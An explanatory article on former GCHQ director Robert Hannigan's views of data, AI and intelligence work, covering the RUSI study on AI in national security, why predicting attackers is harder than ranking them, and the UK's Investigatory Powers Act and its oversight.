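# Robert Hannigan on intelligence agencies' use of artificial intelligence

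## Who is Robert Hannigan, and what did he run at GCHQ?

Robert Hannigan is a former British civil servant who directed GCHQ, the United Kingdom's signals intelligence agency, from November 2014 to April 2017. He has since become a chairman at a cyber security company and the head of an Oxford college. In interviews, talks and a book, he has commented on how intelligence agencies handle data, how openly they should discuss it, and how artificial intelligence (AI) affects the people who attack and defend computer networks. Most of his remarks on AI date from 2021 or later, and many concern companies and hackers more than spies.

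### What GCHQ does

GCHQ (Government Communications Headquarters) is based in Cheltenham, in the west of England. *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (Anderson, 2016), an independent study of surveillance powers for the British government, compares it with its two sister agencies. MI5 investigates threats mostly inside the UK, MI6 collects intelligence and runs covert activity abroad, and GCHQ gathers intelligence from communications around the world. GCHQ also protects the government's own communications and networks. These two jobs are in tension, because weak security makes it easier to read an adversary's messages but leaves banks and hospitals harder to defend. Hannigan firmly supports strong encryption. In a 2022 interview with the Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, he pointed out that GCHQ had helped to invent some of it in the 1970s.

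Signals intelligence is intelligence drawn from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. Britain shares much of this work with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, its partners in the Five Eyes alliance. GCHQ's closest partner is its American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA).

Interception can start from a named suspect or from bulk data, which means large sets of communications or personal records. An agency collects bulk data to find a few people of intelligence interest, though most of the records are about others. Anderson compares this to police obtaining camera footage of a busy street to investigate one crime, when nearly everyone filmed is a passer-by.

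Suppose, as an invented example, that an allied service passes GCHQ an email address used by a recruiter for Islamic State (ISIS) in Syria. According to the UK government's *Factsheet* on bulk interception, issued while Parliament was debating what became the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, GCHQ's systems work on a small proportion of the world's bearers, the channels that carry internet traffic. They then filter that traffic, so GCHQ collects only a fraction of it. Computers search what is left for the recruiter's address and set the matches aside. An analyst may examine them only for a purpose that the warrant allows, and the government gives the example of "attack planning by ISIL in Syria against the UK". Say the search produces three hundred messages. GCHQ doesn't have the staff to read everything, even about known targets, so the analyst uses experience and judgement to choose the dozen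 most likely to be worth opening. One of those mentions a second man's telephone number, which is used in the next search.

None of this requires AI. The computer compares one string of characters with many others, and a person does the thinking. Machine learning, the kind of AI in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules, becomes useful when the analyst has no address to start from or has far too many results.

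GCHQ's *Pioneering a New National Security*, a 2021 paper on the ethics of AI, explains the technique with a medical example. A specialist labels eye scans as healthy or diseased. The software tries a huge number of rules for telling them apart, checking each against the specialist's labels and improving until it finds the one that works best, which programmers call a model. The developer then tests the model on labelled scans that the software has never seen. In a second method, the software learns without labels what ordinary activity on a computer network looks like and flags anything unusual for a human expert to examine. In the invented case above, a model might rank the three hundred messages, or pick out other accounts that behave as known recruiters do. It would also inherit any fault in the data it learned from, which is why Hannigan later worried about data poisoning, in which someone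 corrupts the data so that the system behaves wrongly.

### From Downing Street to Cheltenham

Hannigan came to run GCHQ from elsewhere in government rather than through its technical ranks. He studied classics and became a senior official through the Northern Ireland peace process, on which he advised Tony Blair, then prime minister. From 2007 to 2010 he was the prime minister's security adviser. According to his website, he also oversaw all three intelligence agencies and their funding in that period, and drew up the UK's first cyber security strategy. He then spent four years as the Foreign Office's director general for defence and intelligence, and in 2011–2012 he chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, the body of senior officials that assesses intelligence for ministers.

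Hannigan took over GCHQ at a bad time for its reputation. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had given journalists a large number of documents about how American and British agencies collected communications, and the arguments over law and privacy were still going on. In his first days as director, Hannigan wrote in the *Financial Times* that the big American technology companies had become the "command and control networks of choice" for terrorists and criminals, and he asked them for more help. He later told the Combating Terrorism Center that few people criticised those companies in public at the time.

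Counterterrorism was then GCHQ's biggest single mission, and ISIS made it harder. Hannigan said in the same interview that the allies had in effect controlled communications in Afghanistan, just as they controlled the air. They had no such control in northern Syria, where ISIS's hold on territory put the group almost out of reach from the ground. ISIS was also recruiting in the West through online media, which GCHQ had to understand and then disrupt.

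Such disruption is a form of offensive cyber, which means operations that disrupt or damage an adversary's computer systems. Hannigan shared responsibility for the national offensive cyber programme with the military. GCHQ has since confirmed that it suppressed ISIS propaganda and hindered the group's ability to coordinate attacks on the battlefield, but it did not explain how.

The other large project of Hannigan's directorship was the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps defend the UK against cyber attack. It advises companies and citizens, supports the most critical organisations and manages the response to major incidents. Hannigan led its creation, though ministers made the public decisions. According to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2019–2021* (2021), the chancellor announced a new national cyber centre in a speech at GCHQ in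 November 2015, and in March 2016 another minister gave it its present name and promised that it would open by October. The NCSC brought GCHQ into daily dealings with private companies, and Hannigan has worked among them ever since. When he talks about AI, he usually speaks as someone concerned with the security of businesses and networks, and much less often as the former head of an agency that intercepts communications.

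His website also credits him with the biggest internal transformation of GCHQ since the end of the Cold War, and with promoting technical skills among its leaders. The letters he exchanged with the foreign secretary when he resigned also mention a focus on technology and skills. They give no details, so outsiders can't tell how much of the transformation involved machine learning.

### The partnership with the Alan Turing Institute

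The public record contains one piece of evidence about data science under Hannigan. In August 2015 GCHQ (2015) announced a research partnership with the Alan Turing Institute, a new national institute for data science named after the mathematician who broke codes at Bletchley Park, GCHQ's wartime predecessor. They agreed "in principle" to cooperate on training and on research into data analysis methods. The deal was one of several the institute made in its first days. The University of Cambridge announced it together with £10 million of research money from the Lloyd's Register Foundation and a collaboration with the supercomputer maker Cray.

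Hannigan's recorded contribution is a short, rather formal statement. ITPro's *Alan Turing Institute and GCHQ embark on Big Data research* reported him saying that the Alan Turing Institute would allow GCHQ's researchers, and their colleagues elsewhere in national security and defence, to work with "the best in the field". Scientific Computing World reported that he welcomed the chance to help maintain Turing's legacy. He didn't say in either remark what machines should do in intelligence work.

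The agreement covered methods that people could apply in "open access and commercial environments", meaning outside the secret world. It therefore shows that GCHQ under Hannigan wanted contact with academic data scientists, but nothing about the programs GCHQ was running on intercepted data. The language used in 2015 was also that of "big data" and analytics. By 2021 GCHQ was describing the same institute as the national centre for data science and artificial intelligence.

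In June 2017, two months after Hannigan had left, the institute announced a broader programme with GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence. Research Professional News (2017) listed intelligent data systems, the security of cyberspace, and data privacy and trust among the programme's interests. Jeremy Fleming, who succeeded Hannigan, wrote in the foreword to the 2021 paper that soon after his appointment he had asked to meet some of GCHQ's best data scientists, and that they had shown him "eye-opening" examples of their existing work. Some of that work must have begun before Fleming arrived, but nobody has said on record whether Hannigan supported it or how much he knew about it.

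### Later posts and interests

Hannigan became Warden of Wadham College, Oxford, in 2021. He is also a Distinguished Fellow of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London, and a Senior Fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center. RUSI's profile page, *Robert Hannigan CMG*, also lists him as European chairman of BlueVoyant, a company that sells cyber security services. His own website dates his connection with the company to 2017, the year he left GCHQ. It also lists former advisory posts with the insurer Hiscox and the consultancy McKinsey.

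BlueVoyant gives him a commercial interest in cyber security. In 2025, for example, he told companies that government cannot defend them and that they must watch their suppliers as well as their own networks, which is the kind of service his company sells. The advice may still be right, and many people with nothing to sell give it too. He has not always talked up the threat, though. In 2021 he told an audience that his industry was "great at scare stories" and that he had seen hardly any evidence of criminals or terrorists using AI. He gave that talk at an event run by LORCA (the London Office for Rapid Cybersecurity Advancement), a government-backed programme for security start-ups whose advisory board he chairs, according to his website.

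### What a former director can know and say

Hannigan left office before generative AI, which produces text and images on request, became an everyday tool, and he has never run an intelligence agency that had it. The research paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared two months after his departure, and ChatGPT more than five years after. GCHQ's AI ethics paper came out under Fleming and sets out the agency's position at that time, not necessarily its position under Hannigan. SecurityWeek reported in May 2026 that the present director, Anne Keast-Butler, said GCHQ was working out how to "hardwire cutting-edge agentic AI into machine-speed cyber defense". Agentic AI is software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself.

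The Official Secrets Act also limits what Hannigan can disclose, because it still binds former members of the agencies. In May 2019 he appeared in a Channel 4 documentary, *The Hunt for Jihadi John*, and gave operational details of how the agencies had identified Mohammed Emwazi, the ISIS killer of the title. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the agencies, criticised him and wrote to the cabinet secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, about what it called an "apparent breach" of the Act. The cabinet secretary replied that the government had not endorsed the appearance, and that GCHQ's new director had written to remind Hannigan of his duty to safeguard information and to seek approval before discussing such matters in the media.

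The lack of any sanction bothered the committee at least as much as the broadcast did. In its 2021 report, the Intelligence and Security Committee found it "very surprising" that a former agency head could divulge secrets on television without any substantive action being taken. It called for more scrutiny of former staff who become commentators or join private companies that use what they learned in government, both of which Hannigan has done.

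He was more careful in the 2022 interview. He declined to explain how Britain disrupted ISIS's media, and later declined to say how technology companies could help with encrypted messages. So if he doesn't mention GCHQ using machine learning for some task, the agency may not have done so, or he may not be free to say. Even his general claims about intelligence work rest on experience that outsiders cannot inspect, and they need testing against published evidence where it exists.

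These are landmarks in what he has said on data and AI since leaving office:

- 2021: a keynote at the LORCA event on "myths" about AI in cyber security, covering its use by attackers and the danger of data poisoning. The report is by Hellard, in *AI is too risky for hackers, says former GCHQ boss*.
- 2022: the long interview with the Combating Terrorism Center, mainly on terrorism, with passages on data, open sources and public consent. The interviewer asked how important AI and machine learning had become, and Hannigan's answer mentioned neither.
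- 2024: his book *Counter Intelligence*, on what the secret world can teach about problem-solving and creativity, which came out on 23 May according to Robert Hannigan's website.
- October 2025: an interview from a conference in Riyadh, The Cipher Brief's *Former GCHQ Chief*, on how businesses and governments can adopt AI securely.

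## How does he think agencies should use data and machines in analysis?

In his fullest public answer, Hannigan talked about buying and combining data and hardly mentioned machines. The Combating Terrorism Center had asked him three questions at once in 2022: about AI and machine learning, how agencies like GCHQ should adapt to the flood of new information, and whether Britain needed a dedicated agency for open-source intelligence. Such intelligence is drawn from material that anyone can obtain, such as social media posts or commercial satellite images. He talked about open sources instead of AI. That may mean little, since people asked several questions together often answer the one that interests them. Anyone who wants his views on machines in analysis has to piece them together from what he says about data and about people.

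### Open data and secret data

Hannigan said Russia's attempts to subvert democratic processes had caught Britain and many other countries "napping" because no part of government had the job of watching for them. The secret agencies had limited resources and other priorities, including terrorism, and he was uneasy about them monitoring social media at all. A small group in the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, had tried to follow the flow of information instead, but he called its efforts well-meaning and "arguably ineffective".

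Hannigan thinks government should first make better use of data and analysis from the private sector, which generates most open-source material. He pointed to companies that monitor social media trends and to commercial satellite images of the war in Ukraine, which he thought were often better than the military equivalent. The agencies could then spend their own time on secret datasets and data that only they can legally obtain. He thinks they should compare this material with the open data, which he calls "washing" the two together. He expects the greatest value to come from this comparison because it could expose things the agencies had missed, such as Russian interference in elections.

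He didn't describe a case, but an invented one shows the idea. University researchers notice four hundred new accounts spreading the same false story about a candidate. GCHQ has intercepted an email in which a foreign intelligence officer sends a contractor a list of account names. The researchers can't tell who is behind the campaign, and GCHQ doesn't know whether anyone used the list. If most of the names match, the email suggests who is behind the campaign, and the posts show that the list was used. A simple program can compare the names. Machine learning would help if the contractor had changed them and the accounts could be linked only by posting at the same hours or in the same style.

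Hannigan saw no need for "some huge new bureaucracy" to do this. He said Bellingcat, an investigative group that works from public material, was already doing extraordinary work, as were academic and journalistic organisations. He thought government should draw their findings together and use them alongside its own secrets.

By Hannigan's own account, Britain missed the Russian campaigns because nobody was responsible for spotting them. Buying data from companies doesn't solve that problem, because someone in government still has to decide what to buy, check it and notice when it matters. This doesn't require a huge bureaucracy, but it does require an office with a clear duty, and he didn't say where he would put one. His comparison with the United States doesn't support his argument either. He admitted that he didn't know how much progress Western governments had made, and guessed that the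 Americans had made the most because they had invested in it. But they had also set up the kind of dedicated body he was arguing against, the Open Source Center, which he praised in the same answer and which became part of a new CIA directorate in 2015.

### Finding the dangerous few among known people

Later in the interview, Hannigan made a more specific claim about data and terrorists who act alone. The heads of the FBI and MI5 had recently described lone attackers as the heart of the terrorist threat. He deferred to them as more up to date, but he recognised the trend and attributed it partly to ISIS, whose leader had encouraged sympathisers to attack in the group's name even if it didn't know who they were. Such attackers are a problem for a signals intelligence agency because there are no orders to intercept.

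Hannigan said that successful lone attackers are very rarely completely alone or completely unknown. Most are among the many thousands of people in whom the police and intelligence agencies already have some interest. They are in touch with others, and their behaviour reveals something even when they encrypt their messages. The agencies therefore often have the right name already but fail to pick it out. Surveillance is too expensive to use on more than a few people at a time, so he wanted agencies to use data to choose better, and above all to work out when someone has reached a "tipping point". He promised only a higher percentage of success.

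His example was the criticism that followed the London Bridge attacks. In June 2017 three men murdered eight people on the bridge and around Borough Market. In November 2019 a former prisoner, Usman Khan, murdered two people at an event in nearby Fishmongers' Hall. In both cases investigators found that the authorities had known about the attackers and might have misjudged how dangerous they were.

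Hindsight makes the task look easier than it is. An inquiry starts with the attacker and checks whether his name was on a list, but the agency has to start with the list. Nearly every attacker may have been on it, along with far more people who will never attack anybody.

### What the RUSI study found

GCHQ commissioned the most useful published test of these ideas, a RUSI study called *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security*. Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva (2020) drew mainly on confidential interviews and focus groups with people from the national security agencies. They also consulted police, companies, lawyers, academics and civil society groups, and reviewed the existing literature. After consulting their project partners, they left out or disguised some sensitive material, though they say this did not affect their findings. Readers therefore can't check much of the evidence, and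 GCHQ had an interest in the subject. However, the findings are not especially favourable to the technology, which is some reassurance.

Babuta and colleagues sorted the possible uses of AI in analysis into three groups:

- **Automating what eyes and ears do.** Software turns speech into text, translates it, recognises a speaker's voice or picks out an object in hours of video. It can also spare analysts from watching violent or abusive material.
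- **Filtering and triage of bulk data.** Software sorts what an agency has collected and flags the items that look most relevant, so that an analyst opens those first.
- **Behavioural analytics.** Software uses data about one person to draw conclusions about him, including forecasts of what he will do.

In the earlier invented example of the ISIS recruiter, these would mean translating his three hundred messages, choosing which dozen to open, and predicting which of his correspondents will carry out an attack. Hannigan's "washing" would mostly fall under filtering. The researchers thought AI could find connections within and between bulk datasets more efficiently than people.

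They were much more sceptical about forecasting. They concluded that systems that try to predict individuals' behaviour are likely to have limited value for assessing threats, and that trying to build them for counterterrorism was neither feasible nor desirable. They instead recommended "augmented intelligence", in which software gathers information from several sources and flags important items for a person to review.

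### Why prediction is harder than ranking

Much of the difficulty is arithmetic. In an invented example, an agency has 20,000 people on file, 20 of whom will attack. It buys a tool that flags 95% of the future attackers and clears 95% of everyone else.

- Of the 20 attackers, it flags 19 and misses 1.
- Of the 19,980 others, it wrongly flags 5%, which is 999.

The tool has now flagged 1,018 people, and about one in 54 of them is an attacker. An agency that treated the flag as a prediction would be wrong about 98% of the people it accused. It couldn't keep a thousand people under surveillance, and it would have no grounds for arresting them.

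If the agency instead used the same tool only to decide which files its analysts should read first, ten analysts could get through all 1,018 in less than six weeks, at two hours a file. Those files would include 19 of the 20 attackers, whereas the same number of files picked at random would be expected to include one. False alarms would also do less harm, because each would waste two hours of an analyst's time and have little effect on the person in the file.

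Ranking remains useful even with a far worse tool. One that was right only 70% of the time would flag 14 attackers and 5,994 others, too many false alarms to treat its flags as predictions. But analysts who read those 6,008 files first would come across 14 attackers, compared with about six in the same number chosen at random. The tool only has to push dangerous people towards the top of the pile, even if it can't be relied on about any one person.

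Even with human review, analysts may fail to recognise the 19 among the 999. And if the agency never has time to read the rest of the pile, it has in effect cleared everyone at the bottom of the ranking, including the attacker whom the tool missed. Babuta and colleagues warned of a related danger, that software will screen out a telling detail of someone's case because it had no statistical importance in past cases.

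A figure of 95% is also very generous. Terrorist attacks are rare, so a program has few past cases to learn from, and the researchers found that attackers' backgrounds, behaviour and motives vary too widely to form a consistent profile. They cited a large collaborative project that used machine learning on rich data to predict how people's lives would turn out. Its best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark. Testing the tool would be hard as well, because with 20 attackers, a single extra miss would cut its success rate from 95% to 90%.

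This supports Hannigan's idea of using data to decide whom to look at first, which is a reasonable aim that a modest tool can help with. Spotting a "tipping point", the other half of what he said, is closer to predicting what one person will do, and how feasible it is depends on what he means by the phrase. In a 2019 follow-up on the attacks of 2017, David Anderson, who wrote the review of bulk powers, was more hopeful about behavioural analytics than the RUSI researchers were. They report that he separated signs that an attack may be close, such as trying to get a gun or researching methods of attack, from general signs, such as personal frustrations or a change in someone's usual behaviour. He thought general signs might be useful when the person was already under suspicion.

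Hannigan didn't say whether by tipping point he means an observable event, such as an attempt to buy a gun, or the moment an angry man makes up his mind. Software could plausibly flag an attempt to buy a gun, since it needs no theory of what the buyer is thinking. But if he means the moment of decision, the evidence is against him.

### Human judgement and mixed teams

Hannigan made his most direct remark about machines in intelligence work in the University of Oxford's *From Wadham to GCHQ and back*, an interview from June 2023. He said people were essential and machines could not do it all: "You need human judgement and there is a shortage of the skills needed." He compared GCHQ to the senior common room of an Oxford college, full of seriously academic people, and called it the country's biggest employer of mathematicians and linguists. He didn't say which tasks he would give to machines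 or why people are better at the rest.

Hannigan makes his longer argument for people in his 2024 book, mostly through history. According to *Counter-Intelligence and Challenger*, Ehrman's (2024) review for the CIA's journal, Hannigan describes how Britain's wartime codebreakers recruited people who liked puzzles and were good at seeing patterns, many of them from unlikely professions. One was Dilly Knox, who had spent years piecing together an ancient Greek poet's work from scraps of damaged papyrus. To do that, he had to understand the habits of the scribes who had made mistakes copying the poems. During the war, the codebreakers studied individual German radio operators in the same way and learned to predict each one's errors. Knox was a dreadful colleague, and his superiors eventually took him out of a joint team with the French and Poles and let him do his own research with a small staff.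 He found methods there that other people could use.

Hannigan concludes that an agency needs people who think differently from one another, and managers who know them well enough to place them. He adds that few of the wartime recruits would pass today's hiring tests. He also warns, citing Conway's Law, that large organisations tend to build systems that copy their own structure. Ehrman, a retired CIA analyst, observed that many of the American agencies' daily procedures are the same as they were forty years ago, "albeit computerized". An agency could easily do the same with AI, speeding up a process that it should have dropped.

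Hannigan's *Counter-Intelligence* seems to contain little about AI. None of its 21 chapter titles mentions it, and Ehrman's review reports no discussion of it, even when covering cyber security. The closest point in the review is Hannigan's claim that the Israelis have found autistic people to be very good image analysts, and better than any software at interpreting blurred images, because they concentrate on what is visible and resist the temptation to guess. The review mentions no test behind this claim, and such claims go out of date quickly because image-reading software keeps improving.

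The stories are good evidence that odd, gifted people can do remarkable things when someone manages them well. They are weaker evidence about what to leave to machines, since they are mostly successes from the world wars, chosen by Hannigan, who admires the people in them. As Babuta and colleagues note, studies since the 1950s have repeatedly found that statistical forecasts beat the unstructured judgement of experts in many fields. For predicting violence, though, methods that include some professional judgement have done better than statistics alone. These findings support keeping people involved, as Hannigan wants, but not relying on their instincts alone. He may well agree, since one of his chapters is about antidotes to bias.

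He has continued to argue for the importance of people. In February 2026 he was a guest on *Robert Hannigan on Work at Bletchley Park*, a True Spies podcast episode about how the wartime codebreakers found better ways of working.

### What GCHQ says it does now

GCHQ has been more specific than Hannigan, its former director, about how it wants to use AI. Anne Keast-Butler, its current director, gave her first interview in the post to the BBC in November 2023. The BBC reported that GCHQ had long used forms of AI to translate intercepted communications and was now also trying to use AI to analyse the emotion and meaning of what it collects, so that analysts and linguists could concentrate on the most interesting material.

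Both tasks are among the less ambitious on the RUSI study's list, and in both a person still decides what the material means. Judging emotion is the more doubtful of the two. A system that ranked messages by anger could put someone who is only venting about the government above two people planning an attack who calmly discuss van hire. The BBC did not report how well GCHQ's attempts were working.

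The technology has also improved since the 2020 RUSI study, whose example of rapid progress in language was GPT-2, an OpenAI model that could write coherent paragraphs and do basic translation and summaries. Today's models are far better at all of this, which makes the case for using them on foreign-language intercepts much stronger. Their progress also weakens the study's general finding that no use of AI could replace human judgement, because that finding was based on the tools of the time. The argument against predicting attacks holds up better, because even a model that reads Arabic perfectly has very few past attackers to learn from.

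GCHQ describes the kind of people it needs much as Hannigan, its former director, does. For *Inside GCHQ*, Harding (2025) interviewed Paul Chichester, a senior operations chief whom GCHQ has since made its first "Tech Fellow". Chichester called the organisation "a mix of minds" and said that nobody could solve the hardest problems without thinking very differently. GCHQ welcomes staff with autism, dyslexia or ADHD, and takes people without degrees if they pass its aptitude test. This doesn't independently confirm Hannigan's view, since both men learned it at GCHQ, which also uses it to attract recruits. Chichester also described heavy investment in AI, and expected people who think differently to use it to get ahead of Britain's adversaries.

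## What law, oversight and ethics does he think this work requires?

Hannigan believes elected politicians should set the limits on intelligence agencies, courts should enforce those limits, and the public should know enough about the agencies' work to consent to it. He set out these views in a 2016 speech, while he was running GCHQ, and in the 2022 interview. Both times he was discussing data and encryption, and he proposed no rules for AI.

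### Public consent

When the Combating Terrorism Center asked Hannigan in 2022 about the lessons of the years since 9/11, he said consent is "crucial to intelligence operations in democratic countries". He thought it was probably a mistake not to debate surveillance more openly as the internet spread around the turn of the century. Everyone was assumed to understand what was happening, he said, but he wasn't sure people did. He wanted agencies to have "the minimum necessary powers", but said those powers have to change as technology does.

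Bulk personal datasets are a good example of the mistake. These are large collections of records about people, such as passport details, travel records or telephone directories. According to Anderson's *Independent review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2023), British intelligence had relied on them for more than a century. The public could not consent to the practice because it stayed secret until Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee revealed it in March 2015, four months after Hannigan took over at GCHQ.

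Hannigan also said that the Investigatory Powers Act seemed to strike a balance that people were comfortable with, and that public debate had moved on to what companies like Facebook were doing. He gave no evidence that people were comfortable, and a lack of debate doesn't show it. There was no public debate about bulk personal datasets before 2015 either. When Anderson consulted the public in 2023 about changing the Act, few people replied, but he had not been free to describe the proposals as fully as he wished, so the low response doesn't clearly show that people agreed with them.

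Hannigan was firmest about social media. He said the idea of GCHQ or MI5 "all over everybody's Facebook accounts" smacked too much of a surveillance state and would be unacceptable in a democratic society. But he also wanted government to make more use of companies that monitor social media trends. Intelligence officers would then not have to watch everyone, but people who dislike GCHQ reading their posts may object almost as much to a company reading them for GCHQ.

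The law's rules on bulk personal datasets applied when an agency kept a dataset, but not when it consulted one that somebody else held. Anderson reports that the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, which inspects how the agencies use their powers, recommended in 2019 that the government consider bringing such access under the Office's oversight. The government has since drafted a code of practice on these third-party datasets. The campaign group Privacy International objected to the draft in *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice*.

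### The MIT speech

Hannigan spoke at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in March 2016, while Parliament was debating the bill that became the Investigatory Powers Act. Hannigan (2016), in *Front doors and strong locks*, opposed both a ban on encryption and mandatory "back doors", ways around a product's security that its maker builds in for the authorities. He thought the argument about doors missed the point, which was whether the authorities had a lawful right to access at all, and whether that access was necessary and proportionate.

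He insisted that elected representatives should make the broad judgements about data or encryption, rather than intelligence officials, technology companies or academics, because society as a whole lives with the consequences. He saw his own job as telling politicians what GCHQ could and could not do under different rules, and then working within whichever rules they chose. He said he would never advocate a surveillance state, partly because he wouldn't want his family to live in one.

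Hannigan is clear about who should decide, but he leaves the hardest technical problem open. Under the bill, a company served with a warrant had to provide readable data where that was practicable. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and receiver can read a message, so the company has nothing readable to hand over. It would have to change its product, which might expose other customers. Hannigan said "it depends" whether that would be reasonable, and he hoped technical experts would find solutions to particular problems. Lawfare (2016) published a response to the speech that described a new phase in the debate, in which mandatory back doors were increasingly accepted as a bad idea but politicians still asked technologists what to do instead.

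By 2022 Hannigan was more definite. He said companies would never give governments blanket access, that a ban on end-to-end encryption would be disproportionate, and that agencies should work with companies against particular targets.

Hannigan said less about bulk data in the MIT speech. He called "big data solutions" critical to finding unknown people, such as those planning attacks from northern Syria. He also said British court judgments had confirmed that bulk collection is not bulk surveillance. On that view, in the earlier invented example, GCHQ did not put everyone under surveillance when it filtered their traffic to find the ISIS recruiter's messages. Liberty, a British civil liberties group, objects to bulk powers in principle, so careful rules about which messages an analyst opens would not satisfy it.

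The courts were also less favourable than Hannigan suggested. Anderson noted in his 2016 review that the tribunal for complaints about the agencies had indicated that the legal basis for some of their powers was not clear enough to meet human rights standards. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Big Brother Watch v UK* that bulk interception is not unlawful in itself. But it found that Britain's system before the 2016 Act, which GCHQ was still using when Hannigan spoke, had violated the right to privacy, partly because nobody independent of government approved the warrants.

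### How the Act controls bulk data

The 2016 Act added independent approval. Suppose, as an invented example, that GCHQ obtains an airline's list of two million passengers and wants to search it for people who travelled with a suspected ISIS recruiter. Most of the passengers are of no intelligence interest, so the list is a bulk personal dataset. Under the original Act, as Anderson describes it, GCHQ would have to do the following:

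- **Examine the list.** It has three months to decide whether the rules apply and to seek a warrant, or six if the list was created abroad.
- **Make a case.** It must show that keeping and searching the list is necessary for national security, for fighting serious crime, or for economic interests tied to national security. It must also show that the intrusion is proportionate and consider whether less intrusive means would do.
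- **Get two approvals.** A secretary of state decides personally whether to issue the warrant, and a Judicial Commissioner, who is a senior judge, must approve the decision. This is the "double lock". In an urgent case the minister can act first, and the judge must rule within three working days.
- **Justify the searches.** Analysts must record why they need to look at the data.
- **Apply again.** The warrant runs out after six months unless the minister and the judge renew it.

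GCHQ can use one warrant for a whole class of similar datasets, but health records and other especially private material need a separate warrant. Bulk interception also has a double lock, meaning that both a minister and a judicial commissioner must approve the warrant.

These rules cover keeping and examining a dataset; the agencies acquire datasets under other laws. The rules bind only the intelligence agencies. A police force or business holding the same passenger list needs no warrant from a minister and a judge, though it must obey data protection law.

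Anderson asked how often ministers or judges had refused to renew a warrant for a bulk personal dataset. They had never refused a renewal to any of the three agencies. That may be because the agencies prepare their applications well and drop datasets they no longer need, or because the check is weaker than it looks. The figure doesn't show which, and it doesn't cover first applications.

### Whether the powers are needed

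In 2016 the government asked Anderson to examine the case for four bulk powers: interception, collecting communications data (who contacted whom and when), hacking, and keeping personal datasets. His team studied some 60 cases that the agencies provided and questioned about 85 intelligence officials. Anderson concluded that the agencies had proved the case for all but bulk hacking. They had a distinct case for that power but had not yet proved it, because GCHQ had only hacked specific targets until then. Other methods could sometimes have achieved the same results, but they were often slower, more dangerous or more intrusive.

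In the *Bulk Powers Review* (2016), a summary of his report as Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, Anderson stressed that nobody had asked him whether the powers were desirable or what safeguards they needed, and the review did not consider whether Parliament should grant them. His only recommendation was for a panel of independent technical experts to advise on how new technology affected the powers and how the agencies could intrude less on privacy, and that panel now exists.

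Liberty (2021) objected that the review had found an operational case without testing whether the powers were necessary. It also pointed out that security clearance can take six months, far longer than the review lasted, so the reviewers had to come from the few people who already had it, many of them with ties to the state. The complaint about clearance is fair, though it doesn't show that the reviewers were wrong. Anderson did ask whether other methods would have worked, which is part of any test of necessity. He did not ask whether the results justified the intrusion, because his terms of reference left that to Parliament. His review supports the claim that bulk powers are useful and hard to replace, but it can't show that they are the "minimum necessary powers" Hannigan wanted.

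### How far AI was behind the 2024 change

The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 created a separate system, with looser rules, for bulk personal datasets in which people "could have no, or only a low, reasonable expectation of privacy". Anderson, whom the government had asked to review the proposal, listed news articles, academic papers, podcasts, online encyclopaedias and company registers as likely examples. MI5 and MI6 estimated that about 20% of the datasets they already held would qualify, and GCHQ estimated nearer 8% for its own.

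AI training was a substantial part of the case for this change. Developers often try one dataset after another to see which trains a model best. Anderson reported that MI5 typically took more than three months to get a new warrant for a bulk personal dataset. Data scientists were frustrated at spending months on warrants for standard public training data that everyone else could use. Staff also had to check each dataset for private material before they could apply, which was hard with the largest collections, such as text from billions of web pages.

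GCHQ gave Anderson an example of such training. Its researchers had used bulk personal datasets to build a language model that searches documents for English and foreign-language terms at once. Analysts could then run it on other data that GCHQ held under warrant to find relevant documents in languages they didn't know. The researchers needed the training data only to teach the model how language works, not to look for anybody in it.

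In a July 2023 speech to fellow peers, Anderson (2023, *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate*) put AI first among the reasons for changing the Investigatory Powers Act. He said the agencies were "uniquely constrained" in a world where everyone else was training language models on public data. His written review gives other reasons. Intelligence officers overseas needed a warrant to accept a dataset from military colleagues in the same room, and some datasets lost their value before approval came through. These problems would have existed without AI. When the change became law, the Home Office spoke more generally of "rapidly changing technology and modern threats to national security", according to Police Professional's *‘Urgent changes’ to Investigatory Powers Act receive Royal Assent*.

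The agencies had first proposed to approve these datasets themselves. Anderson insisted that a judge approve them, because an agency will always have an interest in classifying a dataset under the looser rules. He also wanted ministers to approve whole classes of such data. Parliament kept the judge's role, but according to Inside Privacy's *Changes to the UK Investigatory Powers Regime Receive Royal Assent*, the head of the agency now approves the classes instead of a minister.

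Liberty and Privacy International opposed any loosening of the existing safeguards, which they called "wholly inadequate". The government had argued that nobody foresaw how data would grow and change after 2016. Privacy International (2023) replied that those changes were well understood at the time, and that Anderson had written at length about big data and machine learning in a report that preceded the Act. Anderson conceded that most of the trends had been predictable, but thought the speed of progress in AI was striking.

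Privacy International was right about the history, but that doesn't show that a spy agency should need a minister's signature to keep a copy of an encyclopaedia. The stronger objection is about which datasets should require a signature. Anderson gave the example of a hacked collection of intimate records dumped on an obscure website. Anyone who finds it can read it, but its subjects never agreed to that. He therefore rejected a rule under which meeting any one test, such as public availability, would be enough to remove the requirement.

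The government defends the wider system largely by pointing to how much scrutiny it received. The Home Office's *Report on the Operation of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2023) cites three independent reviews, seven parliamentary reports and more than 1,000 proposed amendments. This is the kind of public debate Hannigan asks for, but it doesn't answer the claim that the safeguards are too weak, since Parliament can debate a law at length and still pass a flawed one.

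### GCHQ's ethics paper

Hannigan does not appear to have commented in public on *Pioneering a New National Security*, GCHQ's 2021 paper on the ethics of AI.

GCHQ names four areas in which AI could help:

- **Cyber attacks:** spotting malicious software and tracing where it came from.
- **Child sexual abuse:** finding signs of grooming in messages, and linking the accounts that an offender uses under different names.
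- **Trafficking:** mapping criminal networks, following payments and predicting deliveries of illegal cargo.
- **Disinformation:** detecting faked videos, networks of automated accounts and the organisations behind false stories.

These mostly describe what AI "could" do, and GCHQ gives no results from any working system. Anderson was more definite in 2023, when he told the Lords that the agencies had used machine learning for many years to pick out items of interest from huge datasets.

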